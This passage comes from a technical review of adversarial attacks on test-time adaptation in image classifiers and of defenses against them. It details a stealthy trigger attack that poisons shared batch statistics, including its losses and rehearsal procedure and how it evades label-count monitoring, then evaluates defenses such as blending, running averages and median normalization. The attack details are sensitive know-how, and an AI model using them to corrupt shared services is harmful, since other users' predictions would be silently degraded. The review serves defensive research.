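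The claim that the risk is overstated rests mainly on CoTTA and ROID, which Rifat and colleagues did not attack. Both methods average weights to keep an update from changing the model too quickly, but averaging weights doesn't separate images that share normalization statistics. Their good results with malicious images in other batches therefore don't show that they would resist the Feature Collapse Attack. However, Rifat and colleagues treated each batch as a separate trial and did not measure whether the damage lasts. They also did not report the unadapted model's error rate, so their results don't show whether an attacked model would perform worse than the unadapted one.

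The choice of measure also explains their different results for TePA's entropy loss. In the single-batch trials, the loss raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C by only about one percentage point, to 20.8%. When Su and colleagues let the updates accumulate, a version of the same loss raised the error rate to 33.8%. Rifat and colleagues argue that frequent resets would make such attacks disappear, but whether they would again depends on the interval between resets.

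Even without access to the weights, R.I.P. raised ROID's error rate on CIFAR-10-C by about nine percentage points. Its attacker knew much less than the attackers Su and colleagues tested, so better access doesn't always make an attack more harmful. However, R.I.P. filled every batch, while the attacks by Su and colleagues filled half. Hoang and colleagues add that an ordinary user could cause similar damage by accident. Someone might, for example, keep submitting a photograph because the answer is wrong.

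Keeping this information from an attacker therefore protects other users less than it first appears. A surrogate can largely replace the current weights, and the Feature Collapse Attack works without the correct labels. For attacks within a batch, the most demanding remaining assumption is that the attacker can see other users' images. Rifat and colleagues did not test their attack without that access, but the targeted attack of Wu and colleagues could make up for losing it with a few more malicious images. Damage to later batches depends mostly on the adaptation method and the attacker's share of the traffic. Under the conditions that Su and colleagues set, the earlier studies overstated the risk for methods such as CoTTA, but not for TENT.

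### Evidence from deployed services

None of the six attacks in the first table has been demonstrated on a live service. All the experiments used standard datasets and models that the researchers ran themselves, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* states that its experiments did not target deployed systems. None of the papers identifies a commercial service that adapts one set of weights to the mixed inputs of many customers, or reports a real-world attack on one.

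They offer indirect evidence instead. Cong and colleagues write that autonomous driving and medical diagnosis already use TTA and that test-time training is widespread in the real world. Their references for these claims include the DUA paper and research papers on reading comprehension and object tracking, none of which establishes that a shared public service works this way. A car that adapts to its own camera images receives no inputs from other users, so an attacker would have to put something in front of the camera.

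Wu and colleagues cite Google Cloud's documentation on online and batch prediction as evidence that services process inputs in batches. But a service can do this with a fixed model, in which case no image affects another. Hoang and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer documentation to show that companies rarely disclose the weights behind a public service. This makes the grey-box assumption doubtful for such services, but it is not evidence that any of them adapts to its users' inputs.

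An attack could harm other customers only if the operator uses TTA and lets customers share either a batch or a continuously updated model. The operator could instead keep a separate adapting copy for each customer, but this would take more memory and give each copy less data. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an operator without correct labels might not notice an attack.

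## Attacks that misdirect only inputs carrying a trigger

### What an operator can see without labels

An operator who has no correct labels can still count how often the model predicts each class. Suppose a batch of 200 images normally gives about 20 predictions for each of ten classes, and an attacker makes the model label every dog a cat. The batch now gives 40 cats and no dogs. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how unusual this is:

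$$X^2=\sum_k\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k},$$

where $O_k$ is the number of predictions for class $k$ and $E_k$ is the expected number. Here $X^2$ is 40, and with ten classes only about 5% of ordinary batches exceed 16.9. If the attack changes only half of the dogs, $X^2$ is 10 for one batch, which is unremarkable, but 20 for two such batches taken together.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain when such counts of predicted classes are informative. In their example, a model predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then in 5% of them. The model hasn't changed, so the change must come from the patients. They prove that the distribution of predicted classes changes exactly when the distribution of true classes does, provided that images within each class look the same as before, no new classes appear and the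 model's pattern of errors meets a mild mathematical condition. The proof requires a fixed model, but TTA updates the model, so a change in the counts can come from the users or from the model. Lim and colleagues note that an operator without labels can't tell which.

Extreme failures are still easy to detect. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test in which TENT, run with a very high learning rate, soon gave every image the same label. A monitor that used no true labels raised an alarm shortly afterwards. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) proposes an adaptation method that periodically reclassifies a stored bank of reference entries and checks what share falls into the largest class.

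An attacker who knows about these checks can try to keep the counts unchanged. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested the chi-squared method and several others on samples of 10 to 10,000 images, and warned that none was meant to defend against a worst-case attacker. An attacker can easily change the inputs in a way that doesn't show in the predicted classes.

### A trigger on a clean model

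*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, by Phuc Duc Nguyen and Quang Duc Nguyen, describes an attack designed to avoid detection. The attacker chooses a trigger, in this case a visible mark, and a target label. The attack aims to make the model assign that label to any image with the trigger, whatever the image shows, while keeping the usual distribution of predictions for all other images. Because the triggered images can come from many classes, no single class has to disappear from the counts of predicted labels. The stealthy targeted attack of Wu and colleagues was also meant to avoid disrupting predictions for other images, but its attacker could see the victim's image and the rest of the batch.

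The trigger comes from backdoor attacks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) cites BadNets, an early backdoor triggered by a white square. It also describes how attackers can install backdoors without poisoned data, by manipulating the training process or editing the weights before the model reaches its user. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), some later attacks also require a specially made perturbation at test time but still start from a poisoned model.

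Nguyen and Nguyen attack a clean model, so inspecting its weights or training data before deployment would reveal nothing. Without malicious images in the batch, the trigger has almost no effect. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT then gave triggered images the target label less than 3% of the time. An ordinary backdoor keeps working after the attacker has left because it is stored in the weights, but this attack requires the malicious images to be present when the victim's image arrives.

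The attack is possible because all images in a batch share normalization statistics. The derivative given earlier for one channel, $-\frac{1}{N\sigma}(1+\hat z_t\hat z_j)$, suggests how it can still affect triggered images differently from ordinary ones. Suppose the trigger produces an unusually high normalized activation of 4 in some channel, while an ordinary image has 0 and a malicious image has −1. Slightly increasing the malicious image's activation lowers the ordinary image's normalized activation at a rate of $1/(N\sigma)$ but raises the triggered image's at a rate of $3/(N\sigma)$. An attacker who can find many such channels can push triggered and ordinary images in different directions.

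### How the attacker prepares the images

The attacker has only the original weights and a collection of unlabeled images, and doesn't know which adaptation method the server uses. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore have the attacker rehearse on a local copy of the model. Each of the attacker's images has its own perturbation, initially zero, and the attacker repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Divide a batch of the attacker's images at random into three groups. Between 5% and 20% play the victims, between 40% and 60% play the malicious images (the paper calls them support images), and the rest play the benign images.
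2. Add the trigger to the victims and the current perturbations to the malicious images.
3. Run the whole batch through the original model, with normalization statistics computed from that batch.
4. Calculate how far the victims are from the target label and how much the benign predictions have changed.
5. Adjust the perturbations, and clip them to the perturbation budget.

The random division keeps the perturbations from depending on particular victims or an exact mixture of images. Over many repetitions, every image serves as a malicious one, so the attacker ends up with a perturbation for each. The attacker then adds each perturbation to its image and submits all the images.

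Step 4 uses two losses. Write $\hat V$ for the victims with the trigger, $\hat S$ for the malicious images with their perturbations, and $V$ and $S$ for the same images without these changes. $B$ is the benign group. The attack loss is the ordinary classification loss on the victims, with the target label $y_{\text{tgt}}$ as the answer:

$$L_{\text{cls}}=-\frac{1}{|\hat V|}\sum_{x\in\hat V}\log p\left(y_{\text{tgt}}\mid x;\,[\hat V,\hat S,B]\right).$$

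The brackets show which batch supplies the normalization statistics. The stealth loss compares the predictions for the benign group in an unaltered batch with those in the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{stl}}=\mathrm{KL}\left(p(B;\,[V,S,B])\,\|\,p(B;\,[\hat V,\hat S,B])\right).$$

Neither loss needs correct labels. The stealth loss is stricter than its purpose requires, because it penalizes any change to an individual benign prediction, even if the changes cancel out in the counts.

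Nguyen and Nguyen call this procedure meta-learning and say that it simulates adaptation. But it computes both losses with the original weights, without updating them in between, so it essentially simulates TeBN. The attack should therefore work mainly within a batch, like the Distribution Invading Attack. They did not test whether the trigger still works in later batches that contain no malicious images.

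### Why success and stealth conflict

The attack loss and the stealth loss each have a gradient with respect to the perturbations. If the cosine of the angle between these gradients is negative, a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. Nguyen and Nguyen found a negative cosine in 99.9% of optimization steps.

This is expected from the definitions. The stealth loss is zero when benign predictions don't change, and the attacker can change the victims' predictions only through statistics that the benign images share. Nearly everything that helps the attack therefore also changes the benign predictions.

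Adding the two losses lets the stealth term cancel much of the attack. Standard methods for learning several tasks at once look for a balance between the gradients, but an attacker has little use for a well-hidden attack that fails. Nguyen and Nguyen instead start from $a$ and allow only limited departures from it. The attacker looks for an update direction $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\ \min_{0\le w\le 1}\ \left(wa+(1-w)c\right)^{\top}d\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-a\|_M\le\gamma\|a\|,$$

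and then subtracts a small multiple of $d$ from the perturbations. The inner minimum picks the weighting of the two gradients that $d$ serves worst. The constraint keeps $d$ close to $a$, and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, controls how close.

The distance in the constraint is not the ordinary one. It is $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}$, with

$$M=I+\lambda uu^{\top},\qquad \lambda=\kappa(1-s),$$

where $s$ is the cosine between the gradients, $u$ is a unit vector pointing from the direction of $a$ toward that of $c$, and $\kappa$ is a setting. Without the second term in $M$, the permitted region is a ball around $a$. With it, the region is flattened along $u$, and the flattening increases as the gradients diverge.

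For the two CIFAR datasets, $\kappa$ was 10. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $\lambda$ is 20, and the limit on how far $d$ can depart from $a$ along $u$ falls from 50% of the length of $a$ to about 11%. For ImageNet-C, though, $\kappa$ was 0.01, so $\lambda$ can't exceed 0.02 and the limit falls only to 49.5%. The attack on ImageNet-C therefore used practically an ordinary ball, and its results there provide almost no evidence about the special distance.

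### What the descent theorem guarantees

Nguyen and Nguyen prove that a step along $d$ lowers the attack loss even when the gradients conflict. They assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance moved. For a suitable step size $\eta$, they show that

$$L_{\text{cls}}(\delta-\eta d)\ \le\ L_{\text{cls}}(\delta)-\frac{1}{2\Lambda}\left(\frac{1-\gamma\xi}{1+\gamma\xi}\right)^2\|a\|^2,$$

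where $\delta$ stands for the perturbations and $\xi$ lies between $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$ and 1. Plain gradient descent on the attack loss guarantees a decrease of $\|a\|^2/(2\Lambda)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the new guarantee is a ninth of that in the worst case ($\xi=1$) and about 65% of it in the best case when $\lambda=20$. That is the price of considering stealth at all, and the flattened region can reduce it.

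The theorem covers the step before clipping. The real attack then clips every pixel to the budget, which can change the direction of the step. An appendix takes up the clipped step, using a standard property of projection. If $G$ is the change that remains after clipping, divided by $\eta$, that property and the smoothness assumption imply that the loss still falls when

$$\|G\|\left(1-\tfrac{\Lambda\eta}{2}\right)>\gamma\xi\|a\|.$$

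The theorem requires clipping to leave enough of the step, which becomes harder as more pixels reach their limits, likely late in the optimization. The experiments also used a fixed step size of 0.008 rather than the theorem's, and networks with rectifiers aren't smooth in the sense it requires. The theorem gives a reason to expect progress on the attack, but anything beyond that needs experimental evidence, including the effect on the stealth loss, which may rise at every step.

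### Results on three benchmarks

The server processed batches of 200 images, 100 of them from the attacker. About 9 of the other users' 100 images carried the trigger. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Nguyen and Nguyen tried two triggers, a small patch and a pattern of sinusoidal stripes over the whole image, against TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, another entropy-based method that updates the scales and shifts. The CIFAR experiments used a 32-layer residual network and all five severity levels, and the ImageNet-C experiments used a 50-layer network at severity 3.

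| Dataset | Trigger | Success against TENT | Success across the five methods | TENT's accuracy on benign images, no attack | The same, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Stripes | 89.6% | 89.6–95.9% | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 79.3% | 79.3–93.3% | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Stripes | 66.9% | 66.9–81.5% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 88.0% | 88.0–93.5% | 45.8% | 24.7% |
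| ImageNet-C | Stripes | 96.8% | 95.2–97.0% | 49.1% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 92.3% | 88.5–92.5% | 49.0% | 20.8% |

The attack clearly makes the trigger work. It is much less selective than its description suggests, since TENT misclassified more than half of the benign CIFAR-10-C images when the trigger was stripes. On ImageNet-C the unadapted model had an accuracy of 37.5%, so the attack made TENT worse than no adaptation. (The unadapted CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of only 20.6%, unusually low for this benchmark, so it is a poor standard of comparison.)

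Two earlier attacks, neither designed for triggers, rarely worked when Nguyen and Nguyen used them unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C under TENT, with stripes as the trigger, the attack of Su and colleagues gave triggered images the target label 7.6% of the time, and the Feature Collapse Attack did so 6.7% of the time. When Nguyen and Nguyen put the same losses into their own rehearsal procedure, these rates rose to 25.4% and 54.8%. On ImageNet-C, the adapted Feature Collapse Attack reached 92.1%, close to the new attack's 96.8%. Rehearsing with the trigger therefore seems to matter more on ImageNet-C than the new losses or the way of combining them.

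Network design made a large difference on CIFAR-10-C. With a 50-layer network instead of the 32-layer one, the success rate of attacks using stripes fell to 72.7% against TENT, 47.3% against EATA and 40.6% against DeYO. On ImageNet-C, both networks were highly vulnerable. The type of corruption also mattered. Against TENT, the attack with stripes succeeded 75.8% of the time on brightened CIFAR-10-C images and 97.2% of the time on those with altered contrast.

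An ablation on CIFAR-10-C, with stripes as the trigger, compares ways of using the two gradients. These are the results for TENT:

| Update | Attack success | Accuracy on benign images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss alone | 99.3% | 32.2% |
| Plain sum of the two losses | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| PCGrad, a standard multi-task method | 36.4% | 61.9% |
| CAGrad, another multi-task method | 50.9% | 59.7% |
| Ball around the attack gradient | 82.5% | 49.7% |
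| Full method | 89.6% | 42.9% |

The full method's success rate is about 40 points higher than the plain sum's, but its benign accuracy is 21 points lower. Compared with the ball, its success rate is 7.1 points higher and its accuracy is 6.8 points lower, while the label distributions are about equally close to normal, so it mostly trades accuracy for success. A smaller perturbation budget trades success for accuracy, at a rate that favors the attacker. At 4/255, the full method had a success rate of 55.6% and left benign accuracy at 65.3%, both higher than the plain sum achieved at 16/255.

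### What the attacker has to arrange

Success depends heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. These figures are again for TENT on CIFAR-10-C with stripes:

| Malicious share | Attack success | Accuracy on benign images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 42.9% |
| 40% | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 34.2% | 72.1% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 75.7% |

When 20% of the test data is malicious, benign users are unaffected, but the attack rarely works. It succeeded only 17.3% of the time against SAR, the most vulnerable of the five methods. The attacker had rehearsed with malicious shares of 40% to 60%, so rehearsing with smaller shares might work better.

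Nguyen and Nguyen suggest flooding the service with requests to get enough malicious images into the victim's batch. If half of all traffic is malicious and the server forms batches at random, a batch of 200 will usually have between 86 and 114 malicious images, so the attacker doesn't need precise timing. However, a limit on requests per customer would stop the attacker from sending half of all traffic unless they had many accounts.

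The attacker must also get the trigger into the victims' images, either by sticking a patch on an object that other people photograph or by altering the images before they reach the server. Stripes over a whole image are hard to produce physically. An attacker who can alter the images digitally could instead use an ordinary evasion attack, which requires the same knowledge of the original weights but no flooding of the server. The trigger attack makes most sense when the attacker can place a mark in a scene but can't control the final pixels. Nguyen and Nguyen simulated their triggers digitally, so how well a photographed patch would work is still unknown.

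The operator can also look for a visible patch. A defense that removes suspected triggers from images before classification reduced the attack's success rate against TENT from 79.3% to 51.5%. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, the attack also largely survives median-based normalization and entropy filters, but averaging the weights weakens it more.

### Does the attack stay hidden?

The claim that the attack is stealthy is based on the distribution of predicted labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence of this distribution from the one without an attack was about 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for attacks such as the Feature Collapse Attack, which also produced visible spikes. If one class out of ten took predictions evenly from the others, a divergence of 0.006 would mean that its share had risen from 10% to about 13.4%, and 0.03 would mean a rise to about 18%.

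An operator could detect either change by collecting enough predictions. If the usual proportions are known exactly, a chi-squared test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a divergence of 0.03 after about 260 predictions, and one of 0.006 after about 1,300, which is only six or seven batches. In practice detection is harder, because the mix of images that users send also varies, and an operator who raised an alarm whenever one class rose from 10% to 13% would have many false alarms.

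But Nguyen and Nguyen define stealth only for images without the trigger, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger has to count the predicted labels of all images. About eight of the nine triggered images in a batch receive the target label. If nothing else changes, this raises the label's share among other users' predictions from about 10% to 18%, the same size of change that makes the older attacks noticeable. Counting the attacker's own images as well would roughly halve the rise if the model spread them evenly over the classes. A rarer trigger would be harder to notice, but the lowest rate Nguyen and Nguyen tested was 6% of other users' images, at which the attack on TENT succeeded 87.3% of the time.

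The drop in benign accuracy is the larger weakness. The label distribution can look normal while many predictions are wrong, since a model that labels half of the dogs as cats and half of the cats as dogs still predicts the usual number of each. Errors that cancel out in this way seem to account for much of the drop. The stealth loss penalizes changes to individual predictions, so benign accuracy would have stayed close to normal if that loss had been low, but TENT's accuracy fell by 31 points. Nguyen and Nguyen also average attack success and benign accuracy into one score. Against TENT, the full method scores 66.3 and the attack loss alone scores 65.7.

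Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an operator might blame the fall in accuracy on a difficult batch. An automatic check made before the predictions go out couldn't determine the cause, but an employee could label a few images afterwards. If accuracy is 74.3% without the attack and 42.9% with it, raising an alarm when at most 11 of 20 randomly chosen predictions are right would detect the attack about 90% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that a large fall could reveal the attack, and that they did not test monitors that track changes over time or compare predictions on altered copies of an image. An attacker could reduce the fall by using fewer malicious images or a smaller budget, but the attack would then succeed less often.

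## Defenses that estimate normalization statistics robustly

An attack within a batch shifts the mean and variance that other users' images share. The operator could stop it completely by returning to the fixed statistics saved from training, but would lose most of the benefit of adaptation. Several defenses try to keep most of this benefit while making the shared statistics harder to shift.

### Blending training and test statistics

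Wu and colleagues, who introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, also proposed the first defenses against it. One of them averages the two sets of statistics. If $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are a channel's mean and variance from training, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are those of the test batch, the layer normalizes with

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2.$$

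With $\tau=0$ this is TeBN, and with $\tau=1$ it is the ordinary fixed model. (One sentence in the paper gives the two ends the other way round, but the results fit the formula, since accuracy on corrupted images drops sharply as $\tau$ approaches 1.)

The attacker can't change the training statistics, so only part of the shift in the batch statistics reaches the blended ones. In the earlier one-channel example, ten activations of 10 among 190 benign ones raised the batch mean from 0 to 0.5. With $\tau=0.6$ they would raise the blended mean by only 0.2. But the factor $1-\tau$ also shrinks the shift that the operator wants the model to adapt to. If fog has moved the benign mean by 1 from its training value, the blend corrects for only 0.4 of that. An attacker can also offset the factor by sending about two and a half times as many malicious images.

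On the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with a blend of about $\tau=0.5$, usually about two percentage points above TeBN, and fell steeply only above 0.7. Earlier researchers had used the same blend to stabilize the statistics of small batches, and the training values evidently still help with batches of 200 images.

Choosing the weight is hard because the operator doesn't know how far the data will shift. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) analyzes the choice mathematically, as a tradeoff between the bias of outdated training statistics and the variance and skewness of statistics from a limited test batch. This kind of analysis treats the batch as a random sample of the new data, an assumption that fails when an attacker has chosen some of the images.

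Rifat and colleagues tested blending against their Feature Collapse Attack, which needs no correct labels. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200:

| Weight on training statistics | TeBN | TENT | EATA | SAR | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.0% | 40.2% | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| 0.6 | 36.2% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
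| 0.8 | 34.2% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 33.7% |

Without an attack or a blend, these methods had error rates of 20% to 23%, so most of the damage remained at every weight. Some of the error at 0.8 probably comes from the blend itself, but Rifat and colleagues don't give error rates for blended models without an attack. They conclude that the best weight varies between adaptation methods. Their table hardly supports this, since a weight of 0.8 gives the lowest error rate, or one within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest, for all five methods.

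### Training statistics in the last layers

The attack mostly disturbs the last few normalization layers, so Wu and colleagues also tried using only training statistics in those layers and the blend everywhere else. On ImageNet-C, with a standard network, $\tau=0.6$ and 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, switching the last 8 of the 53 layers to training statistics lowered the success rate of targeted attacks by about 40 percentage points. Switching as many as 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points.

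Together, the two measures lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C by about 50 percentage points for the standard model and about 40 for an adversarially trained one, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The attack had always succeeded against the undefended standard model, so it still succeeded about half the time with both measures in place. With 40 malicious images, the reduction for the standard model was only about 20 points. On the two CIFAR datasets, also with 40 malicious images, the reduction was about 45 points, about 30 of which came from blending.

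Park and colleagues got better results when they reran the combined defense at severity 5. The success rate of targeted attacks, which try to give one image a particular wrong label, fell from above 80% on every dataset to 33.9% on CIFAR-10-C, 16.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 32.2% on ImageNet-C. The defense helped much less against indiscriminate attacks, which try to lower accuracy on the whole batch. On ImageNet-C, it reduced the error rate only from 81.5% to 77.3%.

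### Averaging the statistics over time

An exponential moving average (EMA) extends the blend to earlier test batches. It starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a small weight:

$$\hat\mu_t=\alpha\hat\mu_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\mu_t,$$

with the same rule for the variance. Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the current batch supplies a fifth of the total. When the attacker struck a single batch after a run of benign ones, targeted attacks succeeded in 18.2% of attempts on CIFAR-10-C, 8.7% on CIFAR-100-C and 11.0% on ImageNet-C. This simple average therefore did better than the combined defense of Wu and colleagues in the same tests.

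The running average protects less well when an attack continues over many batches. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate under the indiscriminate attack rose from 21.7% when a single batch contained malicious images to 28.8% when every batch did. This increase of 7.1 points, compared with 4.3 for TeBN, occurs because every malicious image still affects the average when it is used for later users. The average also adapts slowly to real changes in the data. Ten batches after the weather changes, about 11% of the average still comes from before the change.

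Maharana and colleagues describe a related method, MixNorm, which is designed to work with batches of any size. It predicts statistics for each image separately and refines them with a moving average of earlier images. Like DUA's running average, it is only as reliable as the images it uses.

### Adversarially trained base models

The operator can also start from an adversarially trained network. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly perturbs the training images to make the network misclassify them, then trains it to label them correctly. This makes the network's internal features respond less to deliberate changes in the pixels. Wu and colleagues expected adversarial training to help because the perturbed images also disturb the normalization statistics during training, so the network learns to handle such disturbances.

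On ImageNet-C, two adversarially trained 50-layer networks lowered the success rate of targeted attacks by about 80 percentage points when 8 of the 200 images in a batch were malicious. But with 32 malicious images, the attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time. On the CIFAR datasets, attacks with 32 malicious images succeeded 60 to 70 points less often than against standard networks, but larger numbers still overcame the defense. The malicious images could have any valid pixel values, so the networks faced much larger changes than adversarial training prepares them for.

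The networks do better when the attacker has to stay within a perturbation budget. Rifat and colleagues used a wide residual network with 28 layers, trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. They attacked it with the same budget, and then with a budget of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the whole change. These are the error rates under TeBN:

| Dataset | Standard network, no attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | Attacked, 8/255 per pixel | Attacked, length 0.5 |
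|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 17.1% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.3% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 46.4% |

The attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate on CIFAR-10-C by only 2.2 points when its budget matched the one used in training. It raised the error rate of a network of the same type trained with AugMix by 9.0 points. On CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training adds more error than it prevents. It raised the error rate by nearly 11 points without any attack, while an attack on the AugMix network raised it by only about 7 points.

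The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the dataset and the network. Wu and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network was about five points more accurate than the standard one on CIFAR-10-C after both adapted. On ImageNet-C, adversarially trained networks were about ten points less accurate than the standard one without adaptation and about equally accurate with it. Adaptation also recovered part of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean images. In one case, soft pseudo-labeling raised accuracy on clean images from 65.9% to 74.1%.

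Park and colleagues dismiss adversarial training because operators who use TTA have no access to the training process. These operators cannot retrain an existing model, but they can often download one that was adversarially trained, as both research teams did.

### Median batch normalization

Blending keeps the mean and limits its weight. Park and colleagues replaced the mean instead. Their method, median batch normalization (MedBN), calculates for each channel

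$$\eta_c=\operatorname{med}\{z_{nchw}\}_{n,h,w},\qquad \rho_c^2=\operatorname{mean}\{(z_{nchw}-\eta_c)^2\}_{n,h,w},$$

where $z_{nchw}$ are the channel's activations over all images and grid positions. The layer then subtracts $\eta_c$ and divides by $\rho_c$ as usual. MedBN needs no training and no extra settings, and an operator can combine it with TENT, EATA or any other method that computes batch statistics.

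The theorem mentioned earlier supports using the median instead of the mean. A single malicious value can move the mean without limit, but an attacker who controls $m$ of $n$ values can move the median only by a bounded amount if $m<n/2$.

An attacker can shift the mean by any amount. If every malicious value equals the benign mean plus some number $L$, the overall mean moves by $mL/n$, and the attacker can make $L$ as large as they like. The median, however, stays between the smallest and largest benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. This is immediate if the middle value is benign. If it is malicious, there are too few other malicious values to fill either side of it, so there must be benign values on both sides.

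A bounded shift can still be a large one. If the benign activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and all the malicious ones lie above them, a malicious share $r$ moves the median to the point that exceeds a fraction $0.5/(1-r)$ of the benign activations. The table sets this shift beside the success rates that Park and colleagues measured for targeted attacks on TeBN, using CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200:

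| Malicious images | Largest shift of the median | Success, ordinary statistics | Success, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The protection weakens steadily as the malicious share grows, long before it reaches the half at which the theorem stops applying.

### What the median leaves exposed

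MedBN solves part of the problem, as the one-channel example shows. The 10 malicious activations, each equal to 10, move the mean to 0.5 but the median only from 0 to about 0.07. About 19% of the benign activations change sign under TeBN, compared with less than 3% under MedBN.

The scale is another matter, because MedBN still averages squared deviations, and the malicious activations contribute nearly 100 each. The result is $\rho^2\approx5.89$, or a scale of 2.43. This is slightly more than the 2.39 of ordinary batch normalization, and it has to be, because

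$$\rho^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-\eta)^2,$$

so squared deviations from the median can never average less than those from the mean. The benign activation of 0.3 therefore normalizes to about 0.10. It keeps its sign, unlike under TeBN, where it became −0.08, but it has lost two thirds of its size. Larger malicious activations would shrink it further. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the center only.

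Park and colleagues considered a median-based scale too, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances $|z-\eta|$. In the example it rises only from 0.67 to about 0.72. They rejected it because it cost too much accuracy without an attack:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
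| Mean and variance (TeBN) | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% | 81.5% |
| MedBN | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Median and MAD | 18.4% | 46.1% | 85.1% | 85.0% |

An error rate of 85% on ImageNet-C is no better than not adapting at all, judging by the 82.1% that Su and colleagues measured for an unadapted model. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from using the median absolute deviation (MAD) without rescaling it to match the standard deviation. For normally distributed data, the MAD is only about 0.67 of the standard deviation, so normalized activations would be about 1.5 times as large as in training. The formula Park and colleagues give doesn't correct for this, and they don't report results with a correction.

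Without an attack, MedBN lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C. The drop on ImageNet-C is 2.9 points, which is harder to call negligible.

### Results against single and repeated attacks

In the main experiments, which attacked a single batch, the attacker knew about the defense and calculated the statistics with the median when optimizing the malicious images. These are the success rates of targeted attacks with ordinary statistics and with MedBN, using 40 malicious images out of 200 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet-C:

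| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, MedBN | CIFAR-100-C, ordinary | CIFAR-100-C, MedBN | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 83.9% | 19.2% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| TENT | 72.4% | 18.4% | 79.3% | 4.2% | 91.5% | 0.4% |
| SAR | 77.4% | 18.0% | 81.6% | 3.0% | 64.5% | 0.4% |
| Running average | 18.2% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
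| Blend with training statistics in the last layers | 33.9% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 2.0% | 32.2% | 1.1% |

The last two rows suggest that operators can benefit from combining the median with a blend. In Park and colleagues' segmentation test, MedBN reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 69.2% to zero.

MedBN only partly stopped the indiscriminate attack on the smaller images. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised TeBN's error rate from about 15% to 31.0% with ordinary statistics and to 22.3% with MedBN. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the error rate from about 40% to 59.8% and 48.6%, respectively. Smaller batches also weakened the defense. When about 20% of the images were malicious, the targeted attack succeeded against MedBN on CIFAR-100-C 2.8% of the time in batches of 200 but 12.7% of the time in batches of 16, probably because the median of a few images is less stable.

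Park and colleagues also put malicious images into every batch of CIFAR-10-C. With MedBN, the targeted attack's success rate hardly changed from the single-batch attack, at 19.2% for TeBN and 18.8% for TENT. Under the indiscriminate attack with MedBN, the error rate was 27.2% for TeBN and 25.8% for TENT, up 4.9 and 5.5 points from the single-batch attack. By the same rough comparison as before, accumulated damage to TENT's weights accounts for about 0.7 points of error with MedBN, compared with about 3 with ordinary statistics.

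### An adaptive attack that was weaker than the plain one

A defense deserves little confidence until someone has tried to break it with an attack designed for it. Park and colleagues tried to do this by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss,

$$\left|\operatorname{med}(B_{\text{mal}})-\operatorname{med}(B_{\text{ben}})\right|,$$

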